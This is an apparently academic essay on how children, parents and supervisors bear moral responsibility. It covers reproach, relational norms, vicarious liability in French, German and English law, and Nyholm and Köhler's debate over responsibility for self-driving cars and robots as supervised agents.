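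Brandenburg and Strijbos (2020), in *The Clinical Stance and the Nurturing Stance*, found a different approach when they interviewed 11 clinicians at a Dutch clinic for autistic adults. The clinicians thought they should correct patients firmly and show, in a controlled way, that they were angry, shocked or afraid, while making clear that the relationship would continue. From these interviews, Brandenburg and Strijbos developed an account in which the clinician appeals to the patient's responsibilities for the future but does not blame him for the harm he has done. The study interviewed only 11 staff at one clinic and no patients, so it cannot show that this approach is best for patients, but it does show that experienced clinicians can combine real annoyance with a refusal to blame.

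Parents do something similar. *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger* (Brandenburg, 2019) describes an excited four-year-old on a train who shouts about everything he sees and keeps pushing his father's shoulder. His annoyed father tells him to look at the people around him who are trying to work or read. The boy looks round and whispers for the next 15 minutes, then gets louder again as the train approaches a big station. He cannot yet notice this reason to be quiet and act on it by himself, but he can when his father points it out.

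Brandenburg calls this ability responsiveness to reproach. A person has it if reproach can make a moral reason clearer to her and may move her to act on it, immediately or later. The immediate effect can occur without the lasting one. In a television documentary, Earl, a man with severe brain damage, abuses his mother after losing a video game. When the presenter reproaches him and looks pointedly at his mother, who is crying, Earl apologises and hugs her. Brandenburg doubts that he will learn to notice her distress unprompted. Parents usually hope that reproaching a child will have both effects.

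On this account, blame is a kind of reproach which implies that someone was already able to do better and showed disregard for others. A milder reproach need only imply that she can learn to do better. The father on the train can therefore be sincerely annoyed with his son without blaming him. Brandenburg suspects that when Vargas writes of "feigned" responsibility, he means that the judgement that the child is blameworthy is feigned, and that the emotion is often real. She also argues that McGeer cannot explain the difference between a child who needs the reproach to see the reason and a colleague who could have seen it without help, since both are susceptible to blame.

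This view describes the four-year-old better than any theory that says her parent must either blame her or pretend to. It becomes less convincing as she grows. By ten, she has heard many times why she should not throw stones. Even if her parent expects only that she will learn, we can still ask whether she is to blame for not having learned. The answer depends on whether she could have, which is again a question about her capacities.

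### Responsible to a parent before anyone else

None of this yet explains why a restaurant host should not scold a five-year-old who is screaming from boredom. Brandenburg notes that someone who values the effect on moral agency could say that children develop best when their caregivers correct them. Svirsky's *Responsibility and the Problem of So-Called Marginal Agents* gives the relationship between child and caregiver a more basic role than helping the child develop.

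Svirsky identifies three features of how people hold children responsible, all of which appear in the restaurant case. First, the rules can be different. A parent may expect the boy not to scream from boredom, but not expect him to keep quiet, as most adults would, when he burns his tongue on hot soup. Second, the tone can be different, because the parent knows that he finds it hard to control himself. Third, it matters who is speaking.

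The view that children are responsible to a lesser degree can explain the easier rules and the gentler tone. But Svirsky argues that if this were the full explanation, the host could hold the boy responsible to that lesser degree, just as his parent does.

Shoemaker might say that a child understands a demand better when it comes from someone close to him. Svirsky replies with a case about an adult. An alcoholic turns up drunk at eight in the morning, in one version to have coffee with an acquaintance from work and in another to see his therapist. He would understand a complaint from either equally well. Yet the therapist would be negligent to ignore his condition, while the acquaintance should hesitate to mention it.

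Another common explanation is that only some people have the *standing* to blame a wrongdoer. They must have a stake in the matter, belong to the same moral community, and not be hypocritical or complicit. The host meets all these conditions, since looking after the other customers is her job. Svirsky concludes that standing, as philosophers usually define it, does not explain why she should stay silent.

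Svirsky's own explanation is that close relationships create norms. The parent has established with her son that he should not scream in restaurants and there are consequences if he does. The general expectation that people behave considerately in public does not yet apply to him, because he cannot appreciate and live up to it. He is therefore responsible to his parent for the screaming before he is responsible to the host or anyone else. When his parent corrects him, he learns the rules of the wider community without facing its harsher reactions.

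Adults have such norms too. One partner may expect a daily call when the other is travelling, and a friend who knows you have decided to be vegetarian can object when she finds you eating meat. Svirsky therefore sees the boy's case as one of ordinary responsibility. She holds that he is responsible "full stop", because people are always responsible *to* someone.

### Is the child responsible, or may only his parent correct him?

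The host's silence has a simpler explanation: she is leaving the matter to the parent. If the parent had gone outside to take a phone call, the host could surely ask the boy to be quiet, and most parents would not object. Her relationship with him would be the same, but the parent would not be there to deal with him. Similarly, the neighbour may tell the ten-year-old to put the stone down if he can see that nobody else is going to.

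Svirsky could reply that the host briefly takes over the parent's role. That is plausible if the host has agreed to watch the boy, but less so for a stranger who shouts "Stop!" at a child with a stone. Someone who thinks responsibility comes in degrees can therefore accept much of what Svirsky says about the restaurant. They need only add that others should usually let a guardian who is present correct the child.

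Svirsky also has to explain why a parent cannot make a child responsible for just anything by laying down a rule. McGeer compares one way of understanding responsibility to fashion, where the people who set the norms cannot collectively be wrong about what is fashionable. If family rules worked like that, a parent could make a two-year-old responsible for sitting still through a three-hour lunch. Language Goes on Holiday's *Two thoughts on moral responsibility* (2019) quotes Audun Bengtson's reply to a similar objection to Strawson. Bengtson reads Strawson as describing the "grammar" of a shared practice. This reply helps Svirsky less, since one family's rule about lunch is hardly part of the grammar of responsibility.

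Svirsky avoids the absurd result in another way, by saying that norms within relationships are meant to fit the capacities of the people in them, and that nobody can follow a norm without certain abilities. But parents sometimes misjudge what a child can do, and we would then naturally say that the toddler is not responsible for fidgeting because he could not help it. A capacity theorist would say the same. The relationship may determine which rules apply to a child and who should enforce them, but the child's capacities still limit what he can be responsible for.

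Svirsky writes that attention to such cases brings the idea of being responsible closer to that of having responsibilities to other people. But someone can fail in a responsibility without being to blame, as when a sudden illness keeps an adult from a meeting. The restaurant case gives us good reason to think that the boy is subject to his parent's rule, and that she is not pretending when she reminds him of it. It does not show that he deserves blame for screaming, but Svirsky does not need it to, because on her definition people can hold someone responsible without blaming them.

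Svirsky has a stronger case with praise. If the boy lowers his voice because his parent asked him to, and she tells him "well done", her praise is probably sincere and deserved. He is then morally responsible for something at age five, though perhaps not for much. In an article on how an ordinary child's responsibility first gets "off the ground", Mele assumes that only beings capable of acting freely can be responsible. Svirsky's example is compatible with that assumption. It suggests that a child may first become responsible by meeting small expectations at home, provided he is able to meet them.

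### When adults cannot tell what a child is capable of

In his dissertation, *Ideal Adults, Deficient Children* (2012), Burroughs argued that philosophers from Plato to Rawls describe the child as lacking whatever makes the adult admirable. Developmental psychologists now credit children in early and middle childhood with many of the abilities that this tradition denied them. In *Navigating the Penumbra* (2020), Burroughs thinks that neither picture is enough to tell us how to hold children responsible, partly because it is hard in practice to assess a child's capacities accurately. He also thinks that focusing on what each child can do alone neglects the relationships that support her agency and help it develop. Within those relationships, adults can treat children as members of the moral community now and not as "agents-in-waiting".

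Children's capacities are hard to assess, but this does not show that they are irrelevant. A neighbour who finds a ten-year-old beside his cracked windscreen cannot tell whether she foresaw the damage, and her parent may only be guessing. It is also hard to know whether an adult forgot a promise or ignored it, and the difference still matters to how much we should blame him.

The uncertainty should affect how adults respond. Adults who underestimate a child may fail to give her feedback she could have used, while those who overestimate her may blame her unfairly, which is worse the harsher they are. Asking her to help sweep up the glass does little harm even if she could not have known better, so a parent who is unsure can reasonably treat her as capable. The parent should be surer of the facts before taking away her pocket money for six months.

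A parent can usually make this judgement better than a stranger can, which is another reason to let the parent speak first. But the neighbour still has a cracked windscreen. If the child who threw the stone is four and responsible only to her parent, the neighbour cannot expect much from her and will probably turn to the parent.

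## What a guardian is responsible for

When a child cracks a neighbour's windscreen, the neighbour could have any of four complaints against the parent. He may think the parent wasn't watching the child properly, or brought the child up badly. He may believe that parents are responsible for what their children do, however well they watched and raised them. Or he may accept that the parent did nothing wrong and still expect an apology and an offer to pay. The last two complaints are harder to defend than the first two, because they are based on what the child did rather than on the parent's own conduct.

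### Failing to supervise

A guardian who neglects the duty to keep a child from doing harm may be to blame for the harm the child does. A parent fails in this duty by looking at a phone while a four-year-old fills her pockets with gravel, or by seeing a sixteen-year-old pick up a stone and saying nothing. Few people dispute this, since it needs no special principle for families. We would blame a careless lifeguard for the same reason, and American juries have convicted some parents on a similar basis after their children carried out school shootings.

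A guardian's duty to supervise depends on the child and the surroundings. A four-year-old beside parked cars needs someone within reach, while a ten-year-old may need only a clear rule and an occasional glance. Parents also have a good reason not to watch too closely, because a child who is never alone gets little practice in controlling herself. In *Special Agents*, a chapter on parental authority, Noggle recommends that parents of older children gradually stop making decisions for them and keep only a veto over disastrous ones. Noggle has imprudent choices in mind, such as wasting money, but the advice also applies to a child who might throw a stone at a car. A reasonable standard of supervision therefore has to allow for some damage to other people's property.

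A parent who neglects the duty to supervise is not always responsible for the damage a child does. If the child threw the stone so suddenly that nobody could have stopped her, a parent who was dozing is to blame for dozing, but probably not for the damage to the windscreen.

### Raising the child badly

A parent who supervises a child carefully today may have failed to teach her respect for property years ago. Suppose the parent of the ten-year-old has always laughed when the child broke other people's things. The parent may then have derivative responsibility for the windscreen, because the laughter shaped how the child learned to treat property.

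This presupposes that parents owe their children, and perhaps their neighbours, a certain kind of upbringing. In *The Ethics of Parenthood* (2010), Norvin Richards argues that they do. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks parents must bring their children up to empathise with others, treat them fairly and take responsibility for what they do, because people could not live together otherwise. Noggle adds a reason why the neighbour, as well as the child, may complain about a bad upbringing. He sees parents as the child's advocates but also as agents of the moral community, rather like teachers who enforce high standards and do everything possible to help pupils meet them.

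Richards's book defends a view about reacting differently to a wrongdoer because she is "only a child". In a chapter on children's misdeeds, he also claims that good parents use bad behaviour as an occasion for moral education. If he is right, a parent's responsibility doesn't end with repairing the damage. A parent who sends the neighbour a cheque for the broken glass but never mentions it to the ten-year-old who threw the stone has neglected her moral education.

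It is hard to trace a particular throw to a child's upbringing, since two sisters may grow up with the same rules and only one of them throw stones. To be responsible for the result of an upbringing, a parent must also have been able to foresee it. A parent who laughs at breakages can expect more of them, but one who is merely lax about table manners has no reason to. A single stone is poor evidence of a bad upbringing because well-raised children throw stones too. Neighbours probably blame parents for their children's upbringing more often than they should, although a long series of broken windows would strengthen the complaint.

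### The case against vicarious responsibility

Some people would hold a parent responsible for the throw even if the parent was attentive and raised the child well. The philosopher H. D. Lewis disagreed. He wrote in 1948 that nobody is responsible for another person's conduct, and that he could think of no ethical principle more certain. Joel Feinberg likewise held in 1966 that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". Their position is appealing because, if it is unfair to blame a four-year-old for what she could not help, it seems equally unfair to blame a parent who did everything a parent reasonably could.

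Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, quotes both philosophers and argues against them. In his opening example, Jim's 10-year-old son has the job of looking after the household's rubbish. He forgets to secure the lid of the bin, and raccoons scatter the contents over the neighbour's yard. Boult thinks the neighbour may fairly hold Jim accountable, though not in quite the same way as if Jim had forgotten the lid himself. But keeping the rubbish out of the neighbour's yard was Jim's duty, and he gave the task to his son, so Jim failed in his own duty. This makes the example less helpful for cases such as a child throwing a stone, where the child is not carrying out a task for her parent.

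Boult also reports an argument by the legal philosopher John Gardner, which starts from two ways a reason can belong to one person. If you promise to meet a friend, only you can keep the promise, so Gardner calls your reason personal "in respect of conformity". But other people can attend to your reason, for example by reminding you of the time or lending you a car, and the promise doesn't rule out their being required to. Similarly, only the child can comply with her reason not to throw the stone, but her parent can and ought to take account of it.

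Boult concludes that there must be two ways of being responsible. The child is responsible for failing to comply with her own reason. If the parent bears some blame for that failure, it must be a different kind of blame, because the parent could not have complied for her.

The argument explains well why the parent's duty differs from the child's, but it does not refute Lewis, because it assumes that people can bear some blame for other people's failures, which he denied. Lewis could also say that a parent who ignored the child's reasons is to blame for ignoring them, which is the parent's own conduct. Boult considers this objection and replies that criminal law needs a separate idea of the accomplice, someone liable for a part in a crime that another person committed. But an accomplice has done something to help, and none of this shows that a parent who took every reasonable care is responsible.

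### Blomberg on causing someone else's free action

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) accepts Feinberg's claim that one person's guilt cannot rest on another's bad attitudes. But he argues that a person who intentionally brings about someone else's free action can be fully to blame for it.

Blomberg compares two stories in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one, Stringer shoots Mouzone, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and thinks there is an 80% chance that Omar will take revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone, and does.

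Blomberg's argument depends on a stricter version of Sartorio's principle of derivative responsibility, which requires the outcome to come about roughly as the person intended and foresaw. Blame extends to outcomes in a similar way. This is why we hold Stringer responsible for the death in the first story and not just for moving his finger. In the second story he moves his lips instead, and the death again happens as he planned. Blomberg sees no reason why the principle should apply when the means is a gun but not when it is a person. Omar is also fully to blame, and each man's blame is based on his own ill will.

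One objection is that nobody else can cause a decision that is truly free. Blomberg replies with a variation in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison still causes the death. In the same way, it may be up to Omar whether Stringer's words lead to a killing. This seems right, since we cause free actions whenever we ask a stranger for directions and get an answer.

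The principle assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Blomberg suspects that Lewis rejected this assumption. If so, Lewis's view implies that the child herself is responsible only for trying to hit the car and not for the cracked glass, which few neighbours would accept.

For parents, Blomberg's argument matters most when the child is older. A parent might truthfully tell a sixteen-year-old that the neighbour has complained about her to her school, hoping that she will take revenge. If she then throws the stone, the fact that she acted freely does not excuse the parent. But few parents want their children to do damage. Blomberg finds it plausible that someone who negligently causes another person's wrongdoing can also be responsible for it, though less to blame. He leaves omissions aside, and most failures of supervision are omissions. A careful parent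 who wished the neighbour no harm is not to blame on this account either, because the throw expresses no bad attitude of the parent's.

### Owing repair without being guilty

Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility*, defend vicarious responsibility by separating contributing to a bad result from what they call liability, which is having to bear the consequences, for instance by paying. The two usually go together, but a small child who breaks an expensive vase in a hotel has contributed to the damage and owes the hotel nothing. In another example, Emma damages her classmate Anne's new jeans while playing, and Anne's parents ask Emma's parents to pay for them.

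On their definition, a person is vicariously responsible for a state of affairs if four conditions are met. Law or morality prohibits that kind of state of affairs, and someone or something else helped to bring it about. The person is voluntarily in a relationship with that other party, and results of this kind fall within the scope of the relationship. The other party need not be a responsible agent, and one of their examples is a cat that bites a neighbour. A parent can therefore be vicariously responsible for the broken windscreen even when the child is four. This liability does not depend on the parent being at fault, so a careless parent may have to answer for both the carelessness and the throw.

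They also need to explain why it is fair to make a faultless person pay. Legal writers have mostly discussed employers, and Glavaničová and Pascucci find the usual explanations inadequate. One is that employers often have more money than their employees, but some employers are bankrupt. Another is that employers control the work, but they cannot really control what a pilot or a surgeon does. A third is that making employers pay may encourage them to take care, but this does not explain why they should pay when they did take care. Glavaničová and Pascucci instead appeal to the employer's own choice, since someone who hires a worker voluntarily takes on the burden of some of what the worker may do.

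They extend this to parents with some caution. People don't always choose to become parents, but they usually choose to become a child's carer. Someone forced to raise a child, like the couple in the film *Vivarium*, would not be liable for what the child did. They also borrow Scanlon's distinction between what people owe one another because of their choices and whether an act is theirs in a way that opens them to moral criticism. The parent may owe the neighbour a new windscreen without being open to moral criticism for the throw.

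This concedes most of what Lewis and Feinberg wanted. If being morally responsible means being a fitting target of praise or blame, the careful parent is still not morally responsible for the throw and has only a duty to repair the damage. This claim is more modest than "parents are responsible for what their children do" suggests, but much easier to believe.

The weak point in comparing parents to employers is the scope of the relationship. Contracts and case law describe what an employer takes on, but nothing comparable describes what a parent takes on outside the law. Someone who agrees to care for a child does not obviously agree to pay for everything the child breaks. A grandmother who takes in an orphan has chosen to do so, but it would be harsh to tell her that she thereby agreed to pay for the damage. A neighbour whose property is damaged also benefits from living in a society where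 other people raise children, which gives him some reason to put up with small losses.

Parents are more clearly responsible for their children's commitments. Noggle describes them as guarantors who step in if the child fails to carry out a commitment, because other people could not otherwise rely on a child's word. A neighbour who has paid a ten-year-old in advance to wash his car can expect her parent to see that she does it. If she breaks his windscreen with a stone, this role does not make her parent responsible for the damage, because nobody had made him a commitment about stones. But if she promises to pay for the windscreen out of her pocket money and stops after two weeks, he can fairly go back to her parent.

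### Taking responsibility and moral entanglement

Besides paying for the windscreen, many decent parents would feel bad and want to apologise, even if they knew they could not have prevented the damage. Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, asks what they are doing when they "take responsibility" in this way.

Goetze's main example is a father, Alex, whose teenage daughter Betty commits an armed robbery in which several people are hurt. Betty acted freely, and Alex did not drive her to it through bad parenting. He still feels guilty, apologises to the victims and offers to help with their medical bills. Goetze distinguishes three things that taking responsibility could mean here. Alex might be mistakenly accepting that he is at fault, assuming new obligations to the victims, or fulfilling obligations he already had.

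David Enoch had argued that someone like Alex is not responsible at first but has a duty to make himself responsible, by taking on obligations to apologise, explain or put things right. Goetze thinks this often adds an unnecessary step. Suppose Alex shrugs and says, correctly, that the robbery was Betty's decision. According to Goetze, we object first that he does nothing for the victims, rather than that he has failed to take on an obligation to do something.

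Enoch replies with an example based on Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Suppose the driver ought to visit the injured child in hospital several times. Enoch thinks that a driver who never goes has failed to take responsibility, while one who goes once and then stops has taken it but failed to live up to it. This difference would seem to disappear if both simply had an obligation to make several visits. Goetze answers that the driver who went once has done part of what he owed and the other has done none of it. This explains the difference well enough. On Goetze's view, the neighbour can tell a parent who stays indoors that the parent already owes him something, while on Enoch's he can only say that the parent ought to accept a debt.

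Goetze attributes such obligations to what he calls *moral entanglement*, the degree to which a person's identity and agency are bound up with what someone else did. When the entanglement is very close, the person may share the fault, as Alex would if he had told Betty to commit the robbery. When it is moderate, the person is not at fault but already has obligations to make amends, and Goetze places Alex here in the original case. When it is weaker, the person may only have to take on new obligations, and when there is hardly any, no obligations arise. Parenthood is one of the strongest sources of entanglement, but Goetze allows that this entanglement can weaken as children become independent or estranged from their parents.

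The idea captures something that the duty to pay leaves out. A neighbour who receives the full price of the windscreen from a parent who will not look him in the eye has reason to feel that something is missing. But Goetze's single scale combines fault with how central being a parent is to someone's identity, and the two can vary independently. An indifferent father who tells his child to throw a stone is at fault because of what he did, however little being a father means to him. A devoted and careful mother's identity as a mother may help to explain why she should apologise, but it does not bring her any closer to being at fault.

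Identity alone would also create too many obligations. Goetze notes that people demanded that all Muslims answer for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he thinks such demands go too far. He does not explain in detail how they differ from what we expect of Alex. One plausible difference is that a parent has authority over a child and has usually chosen to care for her. If that is what matters, Goetze's account needs something like the voluntary involvement that Glavaničová and Pascucci describe.

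Some obligations to make amends may instead come from the parent's own acts. *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame* argues that a person whose act was not wrong can still have something to make up for, in a way that a bystander does not. Suppose the parent left the ten-year-old alone with the stones to run after a toddler who was heading for the road. Leaving was not wrong, but the neighbour lost a windscreen as a result, and the parent may owe him more than a passer-by would.

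### How courts make parents pay

Civil courts also have to decide whether a careful parent should pay, and their answers differ by country. French law comes closest to vicarious responsibility. French parents could once escape liability by proving they had supervised the child and brought her up properly. In 1997 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court in civil cases, ended this in a ruling about a twelve-year-old cyclist who had collided with a motorcycle. Since then parents have been liable unless the harm resulted from the victim's own fault or from an event nobody could have foreseen or prevented. The court added in 2001 that the child need not have been at fault either. The four-year-old's parent would therefore have to pay for the windscreen however closely they were watching.

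Glavaničová and Pascucci quote a version of the French rule that makes parents liable for minor children "who live with them". In June 2024 the court's full assembly decided that a separated parent who shares parental authority is liable even when the child lives with the other parent, unless a court or public authority has placed the child with someone else. A father may have to pay for damage from a stone his daughter threw while he was in another city. As Glavaničová and Pascucci would expect, his liability depends on his legal authority, and it can hardly depend on his control over her at the time.

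Section 832 of the German Civil Code makes guardians liable for their own failure to supervise, but presumes that failure. Someone with a legal duty to supervise a minor must pay for damage the minor unlawfully causes, unless they can show that they met the duty or that the damage would have happened anyway. The rule also covers people who take on supervision by contract, such as childminders. Under English common law and the systems that follow it, parents are not liable merely because they are parents, and the injured party generally has to prove that the parent was negligent. Many American states have added statutes that make parents pay, often up to a fixed limit, for damage their children do on purpose. *Parental Legal Culpability in Youth Offending*, a review by Sbeglia, Randolph and colleagues, finds it unclear whether holding parents legally responsible deters young people from offending.

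A parent who was looking at a phone would probably have to pay in all three systems. A parent who was watching closely but could not reach the child in time would have to pay in France, would not have to pay in Germany if the parent could prove it, and normally would not have to pay in England. If nobody knows what the parent was doing, the neighbour wins in Germany but loses in England.

The German rule seems the fairest of the three if parents should pay only for their own failures. The neighbour cannot easily find out what happened on the other side of the fence, while the parent was there. Anthony Gray, a legal scholar whom Glavaničová and Pascucci cite, objects to similar arguments about employers because he thinks whoever accuses someone of wrongdoing should have to prove it. That principle matters more when a person risks prison than when she risks a repair bill. The French rule is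 easier to defend as a way to ensure that victims receive compensation, particularly when the parents' household insurance pays. It doesn't support vicarious guilt, since a French parent can pay without anyone thinking she did wrong.

### Which grounds fade as the child grows

The duty to supervise fades most clearly as the child grows up, because it depends on what she can manage by herself. German courts expect parents to watch younger children more closely, and most neighbours would agree. But some of the duty remains at sixteen. A parent who sees her aim at the car should tell her to stop, even though she already knows the glass could break.

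Responsibility for a bad upbringing is different because it can last into the child's adulthood. A man who taught his son to despise the neighbours may still have to answer for that when the son is forty. However, parents have fewer chances to shape an older child, and Richards thinks that grown children are responsible for their own moral character. It also becomes harder to trace a particular act to the parents as the child has more opportunities to reconsider what she learned at home.

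The duty to pay need not decrease while the child is a minor. French parents are as liable for a seventeen-year-old as for a toddler, and the rule stops applying when the child comes of age. A fixed cutoff is convenient for courts but hard to justify if the duty rests on the parent's choice to care for the child, since that choice does not end at a set age. Glavaničová and Pascucci could say that the scope of the relationship narrows as the child grows, although they do not say how fast.

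Moral entanglement depends more on how close parent and child remain than on the child's abilities, so it can outlast every legal duty. If a thirty-year-old man cracks a neighbour's windscreen, his mother had no duty to watch him and will not have to pay. She may well apologise to the neighbour if her son still lives with her, but nobody would expect her to if the two had not spoken for ten years.

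## Supervised agency: acting under someone who can step in

A parent who is watching a child play and could stop her has a duty to watch, and the child is acting under someone else's control. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) bases an account of responsibility on the idea of acting under someone else's control. His subject is self-driving cars and military robots, but he explains the account largely by comparing them with small children.

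Nyholm opens with two crashes from 2016. One of Google's self-driving cars drove into a bus in California, and Google accepted some responsibility. A few months later, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Many ethicists were writing as if such machines act on their own. Some, such as Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, concluded that there may be nobody to hold responsible.

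Nyholm doubts that the machines are so independent. He points out that unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. Someone who chooses to run a dangerous device that works partly at random can be responsible for the harm it does, even though she could not have predicted it. Such a gap could exist only if the machine were an independent agent in some serious sense, so he asks what kind of agent it is.

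### From basic to responsible agency

Nyholm classifies agents by what they can do. An agent with *basic agency* pursues a goal based on how it represents its surroundings. His example, borrowed from Philip Pettit, is a simple robot that moves around a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. An agent with *principled agency* also follows rules about how it may pursue its goals, as a footballer does when trying to score without handling the ball.

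*Supervised agency* adds an authority, such as a referee, who can stop the agent or take over. An agent with *responsible agency* also follows rules, but it can understand criticism of its conduct and defend or change that conduct by appeal to principles. An agent may have any of these kinds of agency in only one domain, such as traffic or a game.

Someone who merely answers to an authority has to stop when told to, but a responsible agent can refuse and give reasons she thinks others could accept. Nyholm says this lets people relate more as equals, because they owe each other justifications and can argue about the rules themselves.

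An agent can be supervised and responsible at once. A professional footballer plays under a referee and is still responsible for a foul. A sixteen-year-old who throws a stone at a neighbour in front of her parent is supervised, but she is also responsible, because she can argue with the neighbour about whether the act was justified. A four-year-old who does the same is excused because she cannot yet do what responsible agency requires, not because she is supervised. Her supervision matters because it means that someone with the abilities she lacks is in charge.

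A ten-year-old is harder to classify as a responsible agent or not. She can defend herself by saying that the neighbour kept her ball, and she can probably see some of what is wrong with that defence. Since responsible agency can be limited to a domain, she might have it for quarrels over a game before she has it for damage to cars. Nyholm does not discuss children of her age, and he gives mostly yes-or-no answers for a car, a small child and an adult.

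| | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act unsupervised |
| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Can act independently | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can collaborate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | No | No | Yes |

The car navigates with sensors and an internal model of its surroundings, and it follows traffic rules. Either the person inside can take over, or engineers monitor the car and update it. It cannot discuss the reasons for what it did. That claim was easier to make about artificial agents in general before language models could produce reasons on request. The small child crosses the room to get her toys, follows her parents' rules and answers to them, but she cannot yet debate whether she should have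 acted differently. In the table, the car and the child differ only in whether they can act independently.

### Who starts the act

To explain this difference, Nyholm distinguishes doing something on one's own from *collaborative agency*, doing it with someone else. For supervised agents, he decides which it is by asking who initiated the activity. If a child plays with her toys because she wants to, he counts this as individual agency, even though her parents are watching and could stop her. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, he counts this as collaborative, even though she does "most of the work". She is serving a goal that the parent set, and the parent monitors and corrects her.

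By this test, an automated car is always collaborating. The traveller decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers set the car's goals for safety and traffic rules. A military robot also serves the goals of its commanders, who can stop using it if they are dissatisfied.

Nyholm then describes an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult initiates, supervises and manages the robbery, and is the only fully responsible agent of the two.

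He treats cars the same way. In a case modelled on the Tesla crash, a traveller supervises a car on autopilot and would take over or give it new instructions if necessary, so the traveller is responsible. In another, modelled on the Google crash, the makers monitor the car and regularly update it to drive as they think it should. He thinks the makers are mainly responsible in this case.

Both descriptions may fit the same car, since the owner can decide where it goes while the company decides how it drives. Nyholm does not try to settle how responsibility divides between them, but he suggests some questions to ask:

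- Who is supervising and controlling the car?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in the better position to see how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

He adds that ownership and people's roles also matter, because not every responsibility depends on direct control. He limits the account to machines that people can control, update or at least stop. He accepts that there might be a real responsibility gap if a robot appeared on a battlefield from nowhere and joined the fighting.

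### Köhler's objection that supervision is not collaboration

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) grants that current artificial agents have supervised agency, and he shares Nyholm's intuitions about the robbery and the two cars. But he denies that supervised agents necessarily collaborate with their supervisors. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. Köhler takes the usual view that this is because they lack a shared intention, so he asks whether a car and its passenger could have one.

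Margaret Gilbert's theory holds that people who share an intention have made commitments to each other, so each owes the others her part and is entitled to theirs. Gilbert does not consider these obligations moral, but Köhler argues that only an agent with the capacities for moral responsibility could have them, which excludes the car. John Searle's theory requires each participant to have a "we-intention", such as "we intend to go for a walk", that is not reducible to ordinary individual intentions. Searle thinks that only biological systems have we-intentions, so the car could not have one. Even without the biological requirement, Köhler says, the theory would give us no clear way to tell whether a car had such an intention.

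He thinks Michael Bratman's theory is Nyholm's best hope, because it asks for less. As Köhler presents it, Anna and Ben share an intention to paint a house if and only if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they paint it because they both have this intention, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

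If Anna is set on painting the whole house yellow and Ben is set on blue, they fail the second condition. A passenger and a car may fail even the first. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car's goal is to reach a certain address. The car can do its job without either of them intending that *they* drive home.

Nyholm might reply that he means collaboration within a chain of command, whereas Bratman describes equals. Köhler considers Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory, in which one party has authority over the other. The person in charge intends the subordinate to adopt the orders as part of her own plans and to adjust the rest of her plans to fit. The subordinate intends to do so, and both know this. But the two must still share an intention, so the car still doesn't qualify as a collaborator, for the same reason as before.

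Köhler is convincing about most car journeys, but he treats Bratman's conditions as necessary for sharing an intention. Butterfill (2012) points out in *Joint Action and Development* that Bratman offers them only as sufficient, so there may be other ways of acting together. In a simpler one that Butterfill describes, two agents act towards the same goal and each can identify the other. Each also expects the other to act towards that goal and expects the result to come from their combined efforts. Two people could move a heavy barrel onto a boat this way without having intentions about each other's intentions. A passenger who dozes off in an automated car does not meet this lower standard either, since she contributes nothing for the car to coordinate with.

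### Using an agent as an instrument

Köhler thinks the humans in Nyholm's car cases are responsible because they use the car as an instrument or design it for others to use as one. The car is unusual because it is also an agent, but people have long used agents that are not morally responsible, such as horses for riding, dogs for finding drugs and cats for controlling pests. We already have norms for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong.

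People who train animals for sale must train them well enough for the job and make sure the user will have reasonable control. If an animal is potentially dangerous, they must reduce the risk, warn buyers and ensure that users know how to handle the animal. The seller must check that all this has happened. A police officer who uses an attack dog must know the risks and make sure the dog's training suits the task. The officer must also keep the dog from harming bystanders, not order it to attack innocent people, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler would hold designers and users of artificial agents to stricter versions of these norms, because he thinks they have more control over a machine than anyone has over a dog.

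Köhler thinks that whether an instrument is an agent makes no difference to responsibility. If a dog and a randomly operating machine each have a 5% chance of harming a bystander, using one is morally no different from using the other. He also denies that unpredictable instruments let people escape responsibility, because someone who sends out an armed robot knowing that nobody can predict what it will do is reckless. Even a reliable instrument can do harm that nobody could rule out. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler would call the harm an accident that leaves no responsibility gap.

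He remarks that Nyholm's questions about cars are the ones we would ask about any instrument. This is fair, since none of them is about whether the person and the car were pursuing a common aim.

Köhler explains the bank robbery in the same way. The adult is responsible because he uses the child as an instrument for his own goals. Köhler admits that this case is messier than the others, because the child has goals of her own, the adult has less control over her than a driver has over a car, and her interests matter morally. Köhler gives this last point too little attention. An adult who sends a child into a bank with a gun seriously wrongs her, and we would blame him for that even if the robbery failed.

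### Can a small child collaborate with an adult?

Nyholm's examples of raking leaves and robbing a bank depend on a small child being able to collaborate. Bratman's conditions make this doubtful, because they require intentions about another person's intentions. Tollefsen (2005), in *Let's pretend! Children and joint action*, objects that standard accounts exclude young children, who do act jointly with others but lack a robust "theory of mind", or understanding of other people's mental states. Tollefsen therefore revises Bratman's account to fit young children's abilities, including joint attention, in which a child and a partner attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so.

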